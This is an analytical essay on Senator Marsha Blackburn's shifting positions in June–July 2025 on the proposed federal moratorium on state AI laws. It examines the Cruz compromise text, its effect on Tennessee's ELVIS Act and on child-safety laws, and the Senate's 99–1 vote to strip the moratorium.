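# Marsha Blackburn's reversal on the federal moratorium on state AI laws, June–July 2025

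## The proposed ban on state AI laws and Blackburn's early opposition

In the summer of 2025, the US Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence. It was a small part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that contained much of President Donald Trump's domestic program. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium through May and June. On June 29, she and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who was steering the moratorium through the Senate, agreed on a five-year version with exemptions. She withdrew from the agreement on June 30, and early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the entire moratorium from the bill.

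Blackburn therefore changed position twice in about a day. Her agreement with Cruz departed from the position she had held since May, and her better-known withdrawal from it returned her roughly to that position. Understanding either change requires knowing why she opposed the moratorium and how it had changed by late June from the ban the House had passed.

### From an outright ban to a condition on broadband money

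Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Congress usually replaces the state rules it preempts with a federal rule. The moratorium, by contrast, would have suspended state AI laws without putting a federal AI law in their place. Supporters thought this worthwhile because they believed fifty sets of rules would slow American AI companies down.

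The House version of the ban began as section 43201 of a House Energy and Commerce Committee draft, *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025). The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. A separate subsection barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The final House text on the U.S. Congress website adds an exemption for provisions that carry a criminal penalty. The House passed the bill on May 22 with the ban intact. The vote was 215–214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

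The ban faced a procedural problem in the Senate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes there, because a minority can otherwise refuse to let debate end. The main way around this is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. That suited the Republicans, who held 53 seats. But a reconciliation bill has to stick to the budget, a restriction known as the Byrd rule after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia. The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, explains how the rule works. Any senator may object that a provision is extraneous to the budget. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the advice of the parliamentarian, the official who interprets the chamber's rules, and overturning that ruling takes 60 votes. A vice president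 can overrule the parliamentarian, but none had done so in fifty years.

A ban on enforcing state laws does not by itself raise or spend federal money. The House included $500 million in the same section, but the Commerce Department would have spent it on computer systems regardless of what the states did. To stay in the bill, the ban needed a real connection to spending.

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released his version of the ban on June 5. It moved the ban into the law that created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal grant program for extending high-speed internet. The text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and denied BEAD money to any state that did not comply with the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy's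 *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, the purpose was to overcome the Byrd rule.

The first Senate draft tied the ban only loosely to the new money. The sentence containing the ban still applied to any "eligible entity," which in practice meant every state, whether or not it took the money. Adam Conner and Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, made much the same criticism in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), writing that the draft resembled a standalone preemption measure and was unlikely to survive.

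The parliamentarian had approved the next version, which called the ban a "temporary pause," according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). Cruz described the arrangement as voluntary. States that wanted a share of the new $500 million would pause their AI regulation, and other states could ignore the pause.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah as an example. The federal government had already committed $317 million in BEAD grants to Utah, but the state had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks. The revised text blocked money available under "this section" from reaching those companies until the state complied, and "this section" meant the whole BEAD law. Utah also had a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were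 dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, the state could have had to choose between that law and its $317 million even if it never applied for money from the new fund.

Cantwell had an obvious interest in reading the text broadly, but the wording gave her good grounds to do so. According to the Center for American Progress, Bloomberg reported on June 26 that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the revised provision might break the rules after all and had advised a rewrite. New language followed on June 27. Conner and Alvarez had published their own list of ways the earlier draft threatened all of BEAD. They acknowledged that the new version addressed nearly all of them, but they still had doubts about one phrase in the appropriation.

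The ten-year moratorium under discussion when Blackburn met with Cruz applied only to states that sought part of the new $500 million, which Cantwell calculated was about 1.2 percent of BEAD funding. States that didn't seek the money could keep enforcing their AI laws. This made the Senate version much weaker than the debate often suggested, and weaker than the House version, which applied to all fifty states.

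### What the ten-year text forbade and exempted

A state that accepted the money could not, for ten years, enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The definition of an automated decision system covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. Cantwell thought this could reach insurance algorithms and the models used to set utility rates. A state could still pass AI laws, but her office reasonably doubted, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, that legislatures would bother to pass laws they could not enforce.

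States could keep laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. They could also charge fees that reflected costs and treated AI like comparable technology. They could impose substantive requirements on AI, including civil liability, only under federal law or a "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." This last exemption mattered most for Blackburn's purposes. A generally applicable law covers conduct by any means, without singling out AI. The standard example is a fraud statute, which applies whether or not the swindler uses a cloned voice.

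It was unclear how much the exemption protected state laws. The June 5 wording joins its tests with "and", so a literal reader could conclude that a law had to satisfy all of them, and that even a fraud statute was safe only if its main purpose was to facilitate AI. That is an odd result, and Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, did not read the text that way. At a press conference on June 18, he said his office could argue that the exemption covered its use of traditional consumer law on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). But he worried that technology companies could argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case in which the product had an AI component, and he saw no guarantee that existing tools would keep up with new products.

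Unlike the House bill, the Senate version had no exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez and Conner discussed this omission in the Center for American Progress' *4 Reasons the Senate's AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025), citing Alabama's law against deceptive AI-generated campaign material and state laws on sexual images of children that specifically mention AI. They also cited a preliminary count by the consumer group Public Citizen of more than 170 existing state laws that the pause would probably override. The figure applies only if every state signed up, so it is best treated as an upper estimate for the narrowed text.

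### The laws Blackburn wanted to protect

Blackburn mentioned Tennessee's ELVIS Act almost every time she spoke about the moratorium. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 extended the state's existing protection of a person's name, photograph and likeness to their voice. Its backers had the Nashville music industry in mind, but the act protects everyone, and it covers simulations of a person's voice as well as their actual voice.

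One of the act's two relevant rules allows a civil suit against anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" another person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorized it. The rule is not limited to AI, so an unauthorized imitation by a human singer could in principle break it as easily as a recording from a voice-cloning program.

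The other rule creates liability for anyone who distributes an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. A software company could therefore be liable even if it had not released any fake songs.

The distinction matters because the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. The rule on use plausibly qualifies. The rule on tools is harder to classify because it attaches civil liability to a kind of software, most of which will be AI in practice. Cantwell's office listed laws that protect performers from digital copies as ones the moratorium would "possibly" preempt, but Blackburn, less carefully, said it would prevent Tennessee from implementing the act.

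Blackburn had two federal bills of her own to promote. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she wrote with Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require online platforms to take reasonable care in their design to avoid exposing minors to harms such as sexual exploitation and the promotion of suicide. The Senate passed a version 91–3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

The other bill was the NO FAKES Act, which she sponsored with Delaware Democrat Chris Coons and others. It would give people a property right over AI-generated replicas of themselves and a way to make platforms remove unauthorized ones (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*). The bill has exceptions for uses such as parody and news reporting, and Google and OpenAI supported it.

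### Blackburn's position in May and June

Blackburn chaired the Senate subcommittee that held the NO FAKES hearing on May 21, the day before the House vote. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that two witnesses criticized the moratorium and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that it would stop laws like Tennessee's. Blackburn then said, between two questions, that Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which was "like our first generation of the NO FAKES Act," and that the state needed those protections. Until Congress passed something "federally preemptive," she said, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things." Klobuchar called it an excellent statement, and the room laughed.

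Blackburn objected to the order of events. She wanted Congress to legislate first, after which state laws could give way. She did not argue that states had a right to regulate AI. NO FAKES, the bill she was promoting that same afternoon, fits this reading. Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, testified in its favor partly because it would remove the need for a "patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks." Supporters of the moratorium made the same argument, but NO FAKES, unlike the moratorium, would have replaced the patchwork with a protection.

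One unscripted remark is limited evidence of her position, but she took the same position four weeks later. On June 18 she appeared at a press conference against the moratorium with Cantwell, Skrmetti and Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general. She said "we need a national standard" and that she was grateful to the states for filling the gap until one existed. She named KOSA among the federal bills that should be moving forward.

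Blackburn also said that a moratorium did not belong in a reconciliation bill and that ten years without enforcement was too long, given what could happen to people in that time. She imagined someone using an artist's name, image and voice to train a language model and create an entire "virtual you." The example goes further than the ELVIS Act, which imposes liability for using a voice or distributing a cloning tool but not for training as such. It does, however, clearly illustrate what worried her constituents in Nashville.

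Her allies that day did not reject preemption either. Brown said everyone recognized that the federal government could preempt state AI regulation, but he thought it should not do so while there were no federal protections. He listed several Washington laws that he expected to lose, including one against deepfakes of political candidates.

Blackburn and the administration therefore meant quite different things by a national standard. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, praised the moratorium for "creating a single national standard for AI" and ending the chaos of fifty different state laws. He treated the absence of state rules as the standard, while Blackburn wanted a federal law that protected artists and children. In June 2025 Congress had passed neither KOSA nor NO FAKES.

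Blackburn was still a significant opponent of the moratorium. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) described her as "a leading GOP critic of the plan" even when reporting her agreement with Cruz, which came eleven days after the press conference.

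## The five-year deal and whether it protected the laws she named

Blackburn began negotiating while she was still campaigning against the moratorium. On June 25, Cruz called out to her after a committee hearing and the two spent about twenty minutes in a side room, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). That week she also sent him her own proposal, which Axios (2025) saw. It would have paused state laws for two years but exempted existing AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, along with civil torts and rules on children's online safety. Her spokesperson said she remained opposed to the moratorium.

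The agreement she announced on Sunday, June 29, gave her less than that. The pause would last five years. The text added examples to the exemption for generally applicable laws: laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness." It did not exempt existing AI laws as such. A new condition, the burden clause, let exempt laws address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden."

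Blackburn explained her reasons in a statement quoted in The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. She said Congress had failed for decades to protect Americans from "Big Tech," and she did not want to "decimate the progress" that states like Tennessee had made in the meantime. Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals." She looked forward to working with him on KOSA and an online privacy law, and she wanted the budget bill on Trump's desk. Axios reported that she also dropped her plan to offer an amendment removing the moratorium.

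The deal only partly met the position Blackburn had stated on June 18. Cruz halved the length of the pause, but she had wanted federal protections first and got only the prospect of working with him later. The five-year text contained no promise of a vote on KOSA or any other bill, and the pause would have started whether or not Congress passed one.

### The case for a pause

Supporters of the moratorium worried about how many rules states might write. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out the argument at length and report that more than 1,000 AI bills appeared in the first five months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. Most bills never become law, so the figure overstates the patchwork of laws that companies faced. But even a few demanding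 states can determine how a model is built for everyone, because a developer generally offers the same model across the country. In a one-page summary reproduced in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), Cruz wrote that no single state should have that power.

Frazier and Thierer cited two pending bills in New York and Illinois that together would have subjected AI developers to separate reporting requirements and regular outside audits. A large company can afford these costs more easily than a startup can. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, calling compliance with a patchwork of state rules "a complete barrier to entry."

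They also had an answer to Blackburn's complaint that Congress was suspending state laws without replacing them. Congress had done the same in 1996, when it barred states from shutting companies out of the telecommunications market, and in 1998, when it barred discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. It replaced neither set of state rules with a new federal regime, and the internet industry flourished. During a pause on AI laws, states could still have applied their ordinary laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products to AI companies, and federal agencies would have kept their powers. On this view, states needed new AI laws only where the old laws had failed, and a pause would give Congress time to identify those failures.

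Supporters added that delay would help China. "We're in a race with China," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a technology-aligned advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune (2025), and a state-by-state system "will only slow us down." This was the least developed part of their case. The endorsements that Cruz's committee collected repeatedly mention China or American leadership in AI, but none includes an estimate of how much state laws had slowed anyone down.

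The agreement looked reasonable for a senator who accepted the general argument for a moratorium but feared for particular laws. Thierer defended it in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, calling five years "still a good start" and the named exemptions a fair response to Blackburn's concerns. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it a pragmatic compromise, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). If the exemptions worked, Blackburn had protected the laws she cared about, and the moratorium would mostly affect laws she had rarely mentioned.

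### The ELVIS Act under the five-year text

If Tennessee had taken a share of the new $500 million, then for five years it could in practice have enforced the ELVIS Act only if the act put no substantive requirement, such as civil liability, on AI systems, or if it counted as a generally applicable law. This test gives different results for the act's rule on use and its rule on tools.

The rule on use may not regulate AI in the relevant sense because, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted, it is not limited to AI. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) gives people a property right in their voice "in any medium in any manner." A court could therefore find the rule exempt without considering the burden clause. A company whose own service sends cloned voices to the public would argue that the rule put liability on its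 AI system, and Tennessee would then have to rely on the exemption for generally applicable laws.

The rule on tools is harder to place outside the moratorium. It creates liability for distributing software, and the five-year text defined an AI system to include any "software" or "tool" that operates even partly by using AI, which clearly covers a voice-cloning program. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds*, another law firm's commentary, describes the rule as aimed at developers of generative AI. The enacted wording is narrower than that, because the tool's main purpose must be to produce a "particular, identifiable individual's" voice or likeness. It covers a program built to imitate one famous singer but may not cover a general voice-cloning service.

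Both rules concern voice and likeness, so both fall within a listed category. They might still not be exempt, because the exemption was for "a generally applicable law or regulation, such as" a law on voice or likeness. Blackburn presumably took this to mean that Congress would treat all such laws as generally applicable. But "such as" normally introduces examples of a class, and a court could conclude that a voice law was exempt only if it did not single out AI. The rule on use would pass that test. Tennessee would also have a decent argument that the rule on tools passes, because it never mentions AI and covers any "technology, service, or device." Frazier and Thierer had advised states to draft in this technology-neutral way. A judge who gave more weight to the rule's practical effect might not be persuaded.

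On the evening of June 29, within hours of the text's release, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis of it. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argues that the text would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The dispute is partly about the grammar of the burden clause. The list of exempt laws ends with "or a body of common law, that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI systems. Common law is the law that judges develop through their decisions, such as the law of negligence. If the burden clause qualified only common law, it would not apply to the ELVIS Act.

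Arnold and Bullock thought the clause qualified the entire list. They pointed to the comma after "common law," which separates the clause from the last item. They also argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a limit on common law alone would have had little purpose. The clause's wording also supports their reading, because it ends by referring to the purposes "of the law or regulation," the same words the exemption uses for statutes and rules at its start. That would be a strange way to refer to common law alone.

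A law could therefore belong to a listed category, count as generally applicable, and still lose its exemption for burdening AI disproportionately. Arnold and Bullock judged this by comparing the burden on AI with the burden on everything else. They wrote that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and outputs, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, took the same view, arguing that laws that protect people from harms caused by AI burden AI "by necessity" (EPIC, 2025).

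This is convincing for the rule on tools but less so for the rule on use, which applies equally to a human impersonator. One could also compare the burden with the law's purpose, since the burden clause refers to addressing AI "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of the law. If the purpose is to stop people from selling a singer's voice without permission, liability for software built to do that hardly seems excessive, and even the rule on tools might survive. The five-year text did not define "undue" or "disproportionate," and a state law had to avoid both kinds of burden.

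Thierer knew about objections like LawAI's and rejected them. He thought the new list "clarifies what was already true," that the moratorium left generally applicable laws alone. He worried more that states would find "creative ways to contort" the exemption and regulate AI without mentioning it. That is a fair prediction about legislatures, but he did not offer another reading of the burden clause, and his prediction gives courts a reason to take the clause seriously. If courts looked only at a law's wording, states could evade the moratorium in the way he feared. Looking at the law's actual burden on AI is an obvious way to prevent that.

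Before the deal, Cruz had gone further, saying in Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* that even the ten-year text did "not impact in any way the Elvis Act." He was probably right about the act's rule on use, but his claim is much harder to defend for its rule on tools. If the ten-year text already protected the act, the new list added only reassurance, while the burden clause added a condition that the earlier exemption had lacked. Arnold and Bullock warned that general laws on facial recognition and data protection might lose their exemption because of this condition. The five-year moratorium may therefore have reached more laws than the ten-year version.

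It was also unclear who would decide whether a state had broken the pause. The Commerce Department could withdraw grant money from a state that it thought had done so. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) said companies could probably go to court as well, because the text itself forbade enforcement and did not leave the prohibition to the department's discretion. It cited *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case about a similarly worded ban on state regulation of airlines. According to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a company could ask a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable before the state sued, or it could wait and use the moratorium as a defense.

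The ELVIS Act raises a further difficulty because artists and record companies can sue under it themselves. The pause applied to states and their subdivisions, so a singer could argue that a private lawsuit was not enforcement by Tennessee. But the exemptions expressly dealt with "civil liability," which suggests that the drafters expected the pause to affect at least some civil suits. Criminal cases would have been simpler, because a violation can also be a misdemeanor, which only the state can prosecute.

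Tennessee would most likely have kept the rule on use, then, and spent some years in court over the rule on tools. Blackburn's statement that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting creators was too confident. Arnold and Bullock's prediction was too sweeping, because the act's two rules are so different.

### Child-safety laws and the other laws she named

The deal would have been less likely to protect child-safety laws aimed at technology. For example, a state law might prohibit social media companies from using recommendation algorithms to show minors videos promoting self-harm. A company could dispute whether software that suggests the next video is an automated decision system, but the definition seems broad enough to include it. The law would qualify as "child online safety," but its entire burden would be on an automated system. It would fail the burden clause if courts compared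 the burden on AI with the burden on other technology, but might pass if they compared the burden with the law's purpose.

Cantwell made this argument in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. She extended it to existing lawsuits, including one in which dozens of state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. This overstated the amendment's effect, because it would have given Meta a new defense, not immunity. A consumer protection statute that applies to every business is also a strong candidate for exemption. She also said states and parents would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden AI, but the amendment contained no rule about who had to prove what.

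Her chatbot examples were more damaging to the deal. A Minnesota proposal would have barred minors from using companion chatbots for recreation, and a New York proposal would have required chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information when self-harm came up. A state could call these child-safety laws, but it would struggle to call them generally applicable, because they apply only to AI and no other industry would share the burden. Texas, Cruz's own state, had just approved a similar measure, which according to Reuters barred the use of AI to encourage people to harm themselves.

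Some laws that Blackburn admired did not fit the list. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, a column published the week after the vote, Blackburn (2025) praised North Dakota for banning the use of AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. Stalking was not on the list. North Dakota could have prosecuted a stalker under a general harassment law, but a provision written for AI-powered machines would have had little protection. She also praised Arkansas for acting against sexually explicit AI images of real people and AI copyright infringement. The list covered sexual images of children and arguably other uses of a person's image, but it did not mention copyright.

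### Whether states could refuse the money

All of this would have applied only to states that took the new money. Cruz's office described the pause as voluntary, and the five-year text supported that description better than the earlier drafts had. Two days before the deal, Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had criticized the older wording. Weiner (2025), in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, pointed out that Cruz could easily have limited the conditions to the new $500 million by citing the subsection that appropriated it. The five-year text did cite it, so the pause, the certification requirement and the new power to withdraw grants applied only to states that had received part of that money. Under this wording, Cantwell's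 original argument that Utah could lose its existing grant without seeking new money no longer held.

Cantwell then argued instead that Lutnick could distribute the $500 million by formula, without waiting for applications, and refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless it included the new money. The state would then have to accept the moratorium to build its network. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong" (Neenan, 2025, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*).

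The amendment did not expressly give Lutnick that power, but it also did not say that states had to apply for the money or could decline it. The promise that a state would be bound "if - and only if" it chose to participate appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, Cruz's summary of an earlier draft, which would not have bound the department. The department already had considerable leverage. States could not spend most of their BEAD money without further NTIA approval, and their revised plans were due by September 4. Weiner wrote that NTIA can attach new conditions when it gives approval. On June 9, NTIA had changed the program's rules even though the states already had grant agreements. Its decisions would also be unusually hard to challenge in court. Lutnick might have tried what Cantwell described, and a state that wanted to resist would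 have been in a weak position.

There was less disagreement about states that did take the money. The Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds" from a participating state that broke the pause, and those words were not limited to the new money. Cruz's office accepted that such a state could lose its original BEAD grant too. The amendment set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk contracts, which left $475 million to distribute. If NTIA had divided that in the same proportions as the original program, Texas would have received about $37 million. By accepting it, the state would have risked losing its existing $3.3 billion in BEAD funding if its reading of "undue or disproportionate burden" proved wrong.

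A cautious state would have declined that offer if it could, and declining was Tennessee's most reliable way to protect both parts of the ELVIS Act. But California and Colorado, whose AI laws most worried the moratorium's supporters, could also have declined, which would have left the patchwork of state laws in place. Nearly every state would have had to join for the pause to produce something close to a single national rule. That was unlikely on these terms unless Lutnick used the kind of pressure that Cantwell predicted and Cruz's office said was not possible.

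## Why Blackburn withdrew and how the Senate came to vote 99–1

Blackburn agreed with Cruz on the five-year text on Sunday and rejected it on Monday. The text does not appear to have changed in between, so its defects alone cannot explain her reversal.

### From the announcement to the vote

The Senate held its "vote-a-rama" on Monday, June 30. This is a long series of votes near the end of a budget reconciliation debate, in which senators can offer any number of amendments and force a vote on each. Most of the known times of that day's events come from Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published by The Verge.

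Early on Monday, most people following the bill thought the moratorium was safe. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Davis wanted the first hour of the show. Bannon disliked the moratorium but had assumed that if Blackburn could accept the compromise, his audience could too. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original." The two spent much of the day urging listeners to call their senators. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn by phone that morning and says he told her that his audience would support her and she did not have to compromise.

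Groups on the left were making much the same complaint. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, called the five-year text "dangerously worse than the original version" because the burden clause would limit even long-standing common law. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Their announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, collects objections from more than twenty organizations and also quotes Bannon and Davis.

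By 2 p.m. a lobbyist with Republican connections had heard that Blackburn would offer her own amendment to remove the moratorium. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Blackburn released her statement at 8 p.m. An hour later she filed the amendment with Cantwell as cosponsor. Its entire operative text is "Strike section 40012." Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, then signed on. At about 10 p.m. Cruz told a reporter that "the night is young."

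Cruz had given up by the time the Senate reached the issue at about 4 a.m. According to the Congressional Record (2025), he called up the five-year text, which still had Blackburn's name on it, complained that "the other side backed out," and withdrew it. He then suggested that the Senate adopt the strike amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The amendment passed 99 to 1 in Record Vote 363, at around 4:30 a.m. according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

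### What Blackburn said

Blackburn explained her withdrawal three times between Monday night and Tuesday. In the first statement, which Fox News quoted at length, she thanked Cruz for his efforts but called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She argued that Congress could not stop the states from protecting their own people until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA and a law on online privacy.

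Blackburn mentioned KOSA as a law that Congress should pass before it blocked the states, a position she had held since May. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) instead took her to mean that the five-year text did not go as far as KOSA in letting states protect children.

On the Senate floor, Blackburn said "there were problems with the language," without identifying them. She regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, as well as House members who had raised concerns. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said of the Senate, noting that it had not passed online privacy legislation, the NO FAKES Act or the COPIED Act, another AI bill. She said the states had acted to protect children online and the name, image and likeness of entertainers,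 broadcasters, podcasters and authors.

Her third explanation was a press release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). It repeated the line about kids, creators and conservatives and the demand that federal legislation come first, and it included a statement of thanks from Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti.

Blackburn mentioned children and creators in all three statements. She mentioned conservatives only in the two written ones, and governors and attorneys general only on the floor. She did not name the ELVIS Act in any of them, although it had been her standard example for weeks. The omission probably means little, because "creators" and "name, image, likeness" cover the same subject.

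Blackburn's Monday list included conservatives. On Sunday, when she announced the deal, she had spoken of "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals." Davis later gave Nguyen a list similar to her Monday one, saying that AI companies wanted to steal copyrights, harm children and "cancel conservatives." He may have suggested the word to Blackburn, but many Republicans already believed that technology companies had suppressed conservative speech, so she could have added it on her own.

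### Defective language and missing federal laws

Blackburn said she withdrew because the text was flawed and Congress had not yet passed protections of its own. Both claims were fair. The burden clause put part of the ELVIS Act and many child-safety laws at risk, and Congress had passed neither KOSA nor a general online privacy law.

But both claims were just as true on Sunday, and she had still accepted the burden clause and a pause that would begin whether or not Congress legislated. The two-year pause she had offered Cruz a few days earlier also does not seem to have depended on a federal law passing first.

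Blackburn may not have understood on Sunday what the burden clause could do. She and Cruz released the text late that day, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that they had written it "without our input." That same evening, LawAI published an analysis arguing that the clause would probably defeat the exemption for the ELVIS Act. On Monday the clause drew particular criticism, according to Axios. If Blackburn thought she had protected Tennessee's law, hearing from several critics that she probably hadn't would have given her a good reason to withdraw.

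This account of her motive is plausible, but it is an inference, because Blackburn never said which words were the problem or that she had misread them. It also makes her explanation partly dependent on her critics, because somebody had to point out the flaw. Her first statement hints at this, since she said the language was unacceptable to the people who needed protection, not that she had found it unacceptable herself.

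### Pressure from conservatives and child-safety groups

Those critics came from both the right and the left, and people on each side have received credit for changing her mind. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the moratorium failed entirely because of Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, said events "basically went down the way" the two men described.

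There is some evidence for this beyond their own word. Bannon announced Blackburn's decision two hours before she did and said he had just heard it from her, so he was evidently in close contact with her on Monday. That doesn't prove he persuaded her, and her spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that he had. Bannon and Davis also had an obvious interest in looking powerful. Davis said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators and "lit up their Senate switchboards." Spread evenly, that is 90 contacts per office, which is noticeable but hardly overwhelming for a national campaign on a major bill.

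Chow (2025), in *Marsha Blackburn*, a profile for TIME, gives more weight to child-safety advocates, attributing the withdrawal to loud criticism, "especially from those in the kids online safety community." He does not say how he knows, but the groups' objections on Monday are well documented. A coalition of more than 130 organizations working on child safety, consumer protection and technology argued, much as EPIC did, that many recent state laws "burden AI systems by design." Parents of children who had died after online harms had written to Congress the week before. One of them, Megan Garcia, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

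These objections were especially awkward for Blackburn because she had justified the deal as a way to protect children and creators and had spent years working with parents on KOSA. Once child-safety groups rejected the deal, she could no longer easily present it as a victory for them.

Bannon may also have mattered because he offered Blackburn political cover. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published before the deal, described Republican senators as facing a difficult choice between preserving their states' AI laws and supporting the administration. Leaving a compromise that the president reportedly liked could have angered his supporters. Bannon, whose audience consists largely of those supporters, told Blackburn that they would defend her. The child-safety groups could give her a reason to withdraw, but not this cover. The available evidence fits a combination of the groups' reason and Bannon's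 cover better than it fits the explanation that Bannon simply talked her out of the deal, though it can't rule that explanation out.

There is less evidence of pressure from the music industry. Songwriters of North America, an advocacy group for people Blackburn wanted to protect, rejected the compromise on Monday as "far too tech industry-friendly" and said any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. But the main accounts of the day do not describe Nashville's artists or record companies pressing her to withdraw.

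State officials had objected earlier to the moratorium as a whole. More than 260 state legislators, from all fifty states, had written to Congress against it. Forty attorneys general had called it "irresponsible," according to StateScoop. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked congressional leaders to remove it. They wrote that they supported Trump's bill and his goal of American dominance in AI but could not support taking away "states' powers to protect our citizens."

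Blackburn cited all three groups of officials on the floor. Their letters came before the deal and did not stop her from making it, so they do not explain what changed on Monday. The letters probably did more to weaken support among other Republicans. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, asked Cruz and his fellow Texas senator John Cornyn to drop the provision. She told Woolf in an interview for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just finished its session and would not meet again for two years. Cornyn had already expressed concern about what would happen to Texas's new AI law.

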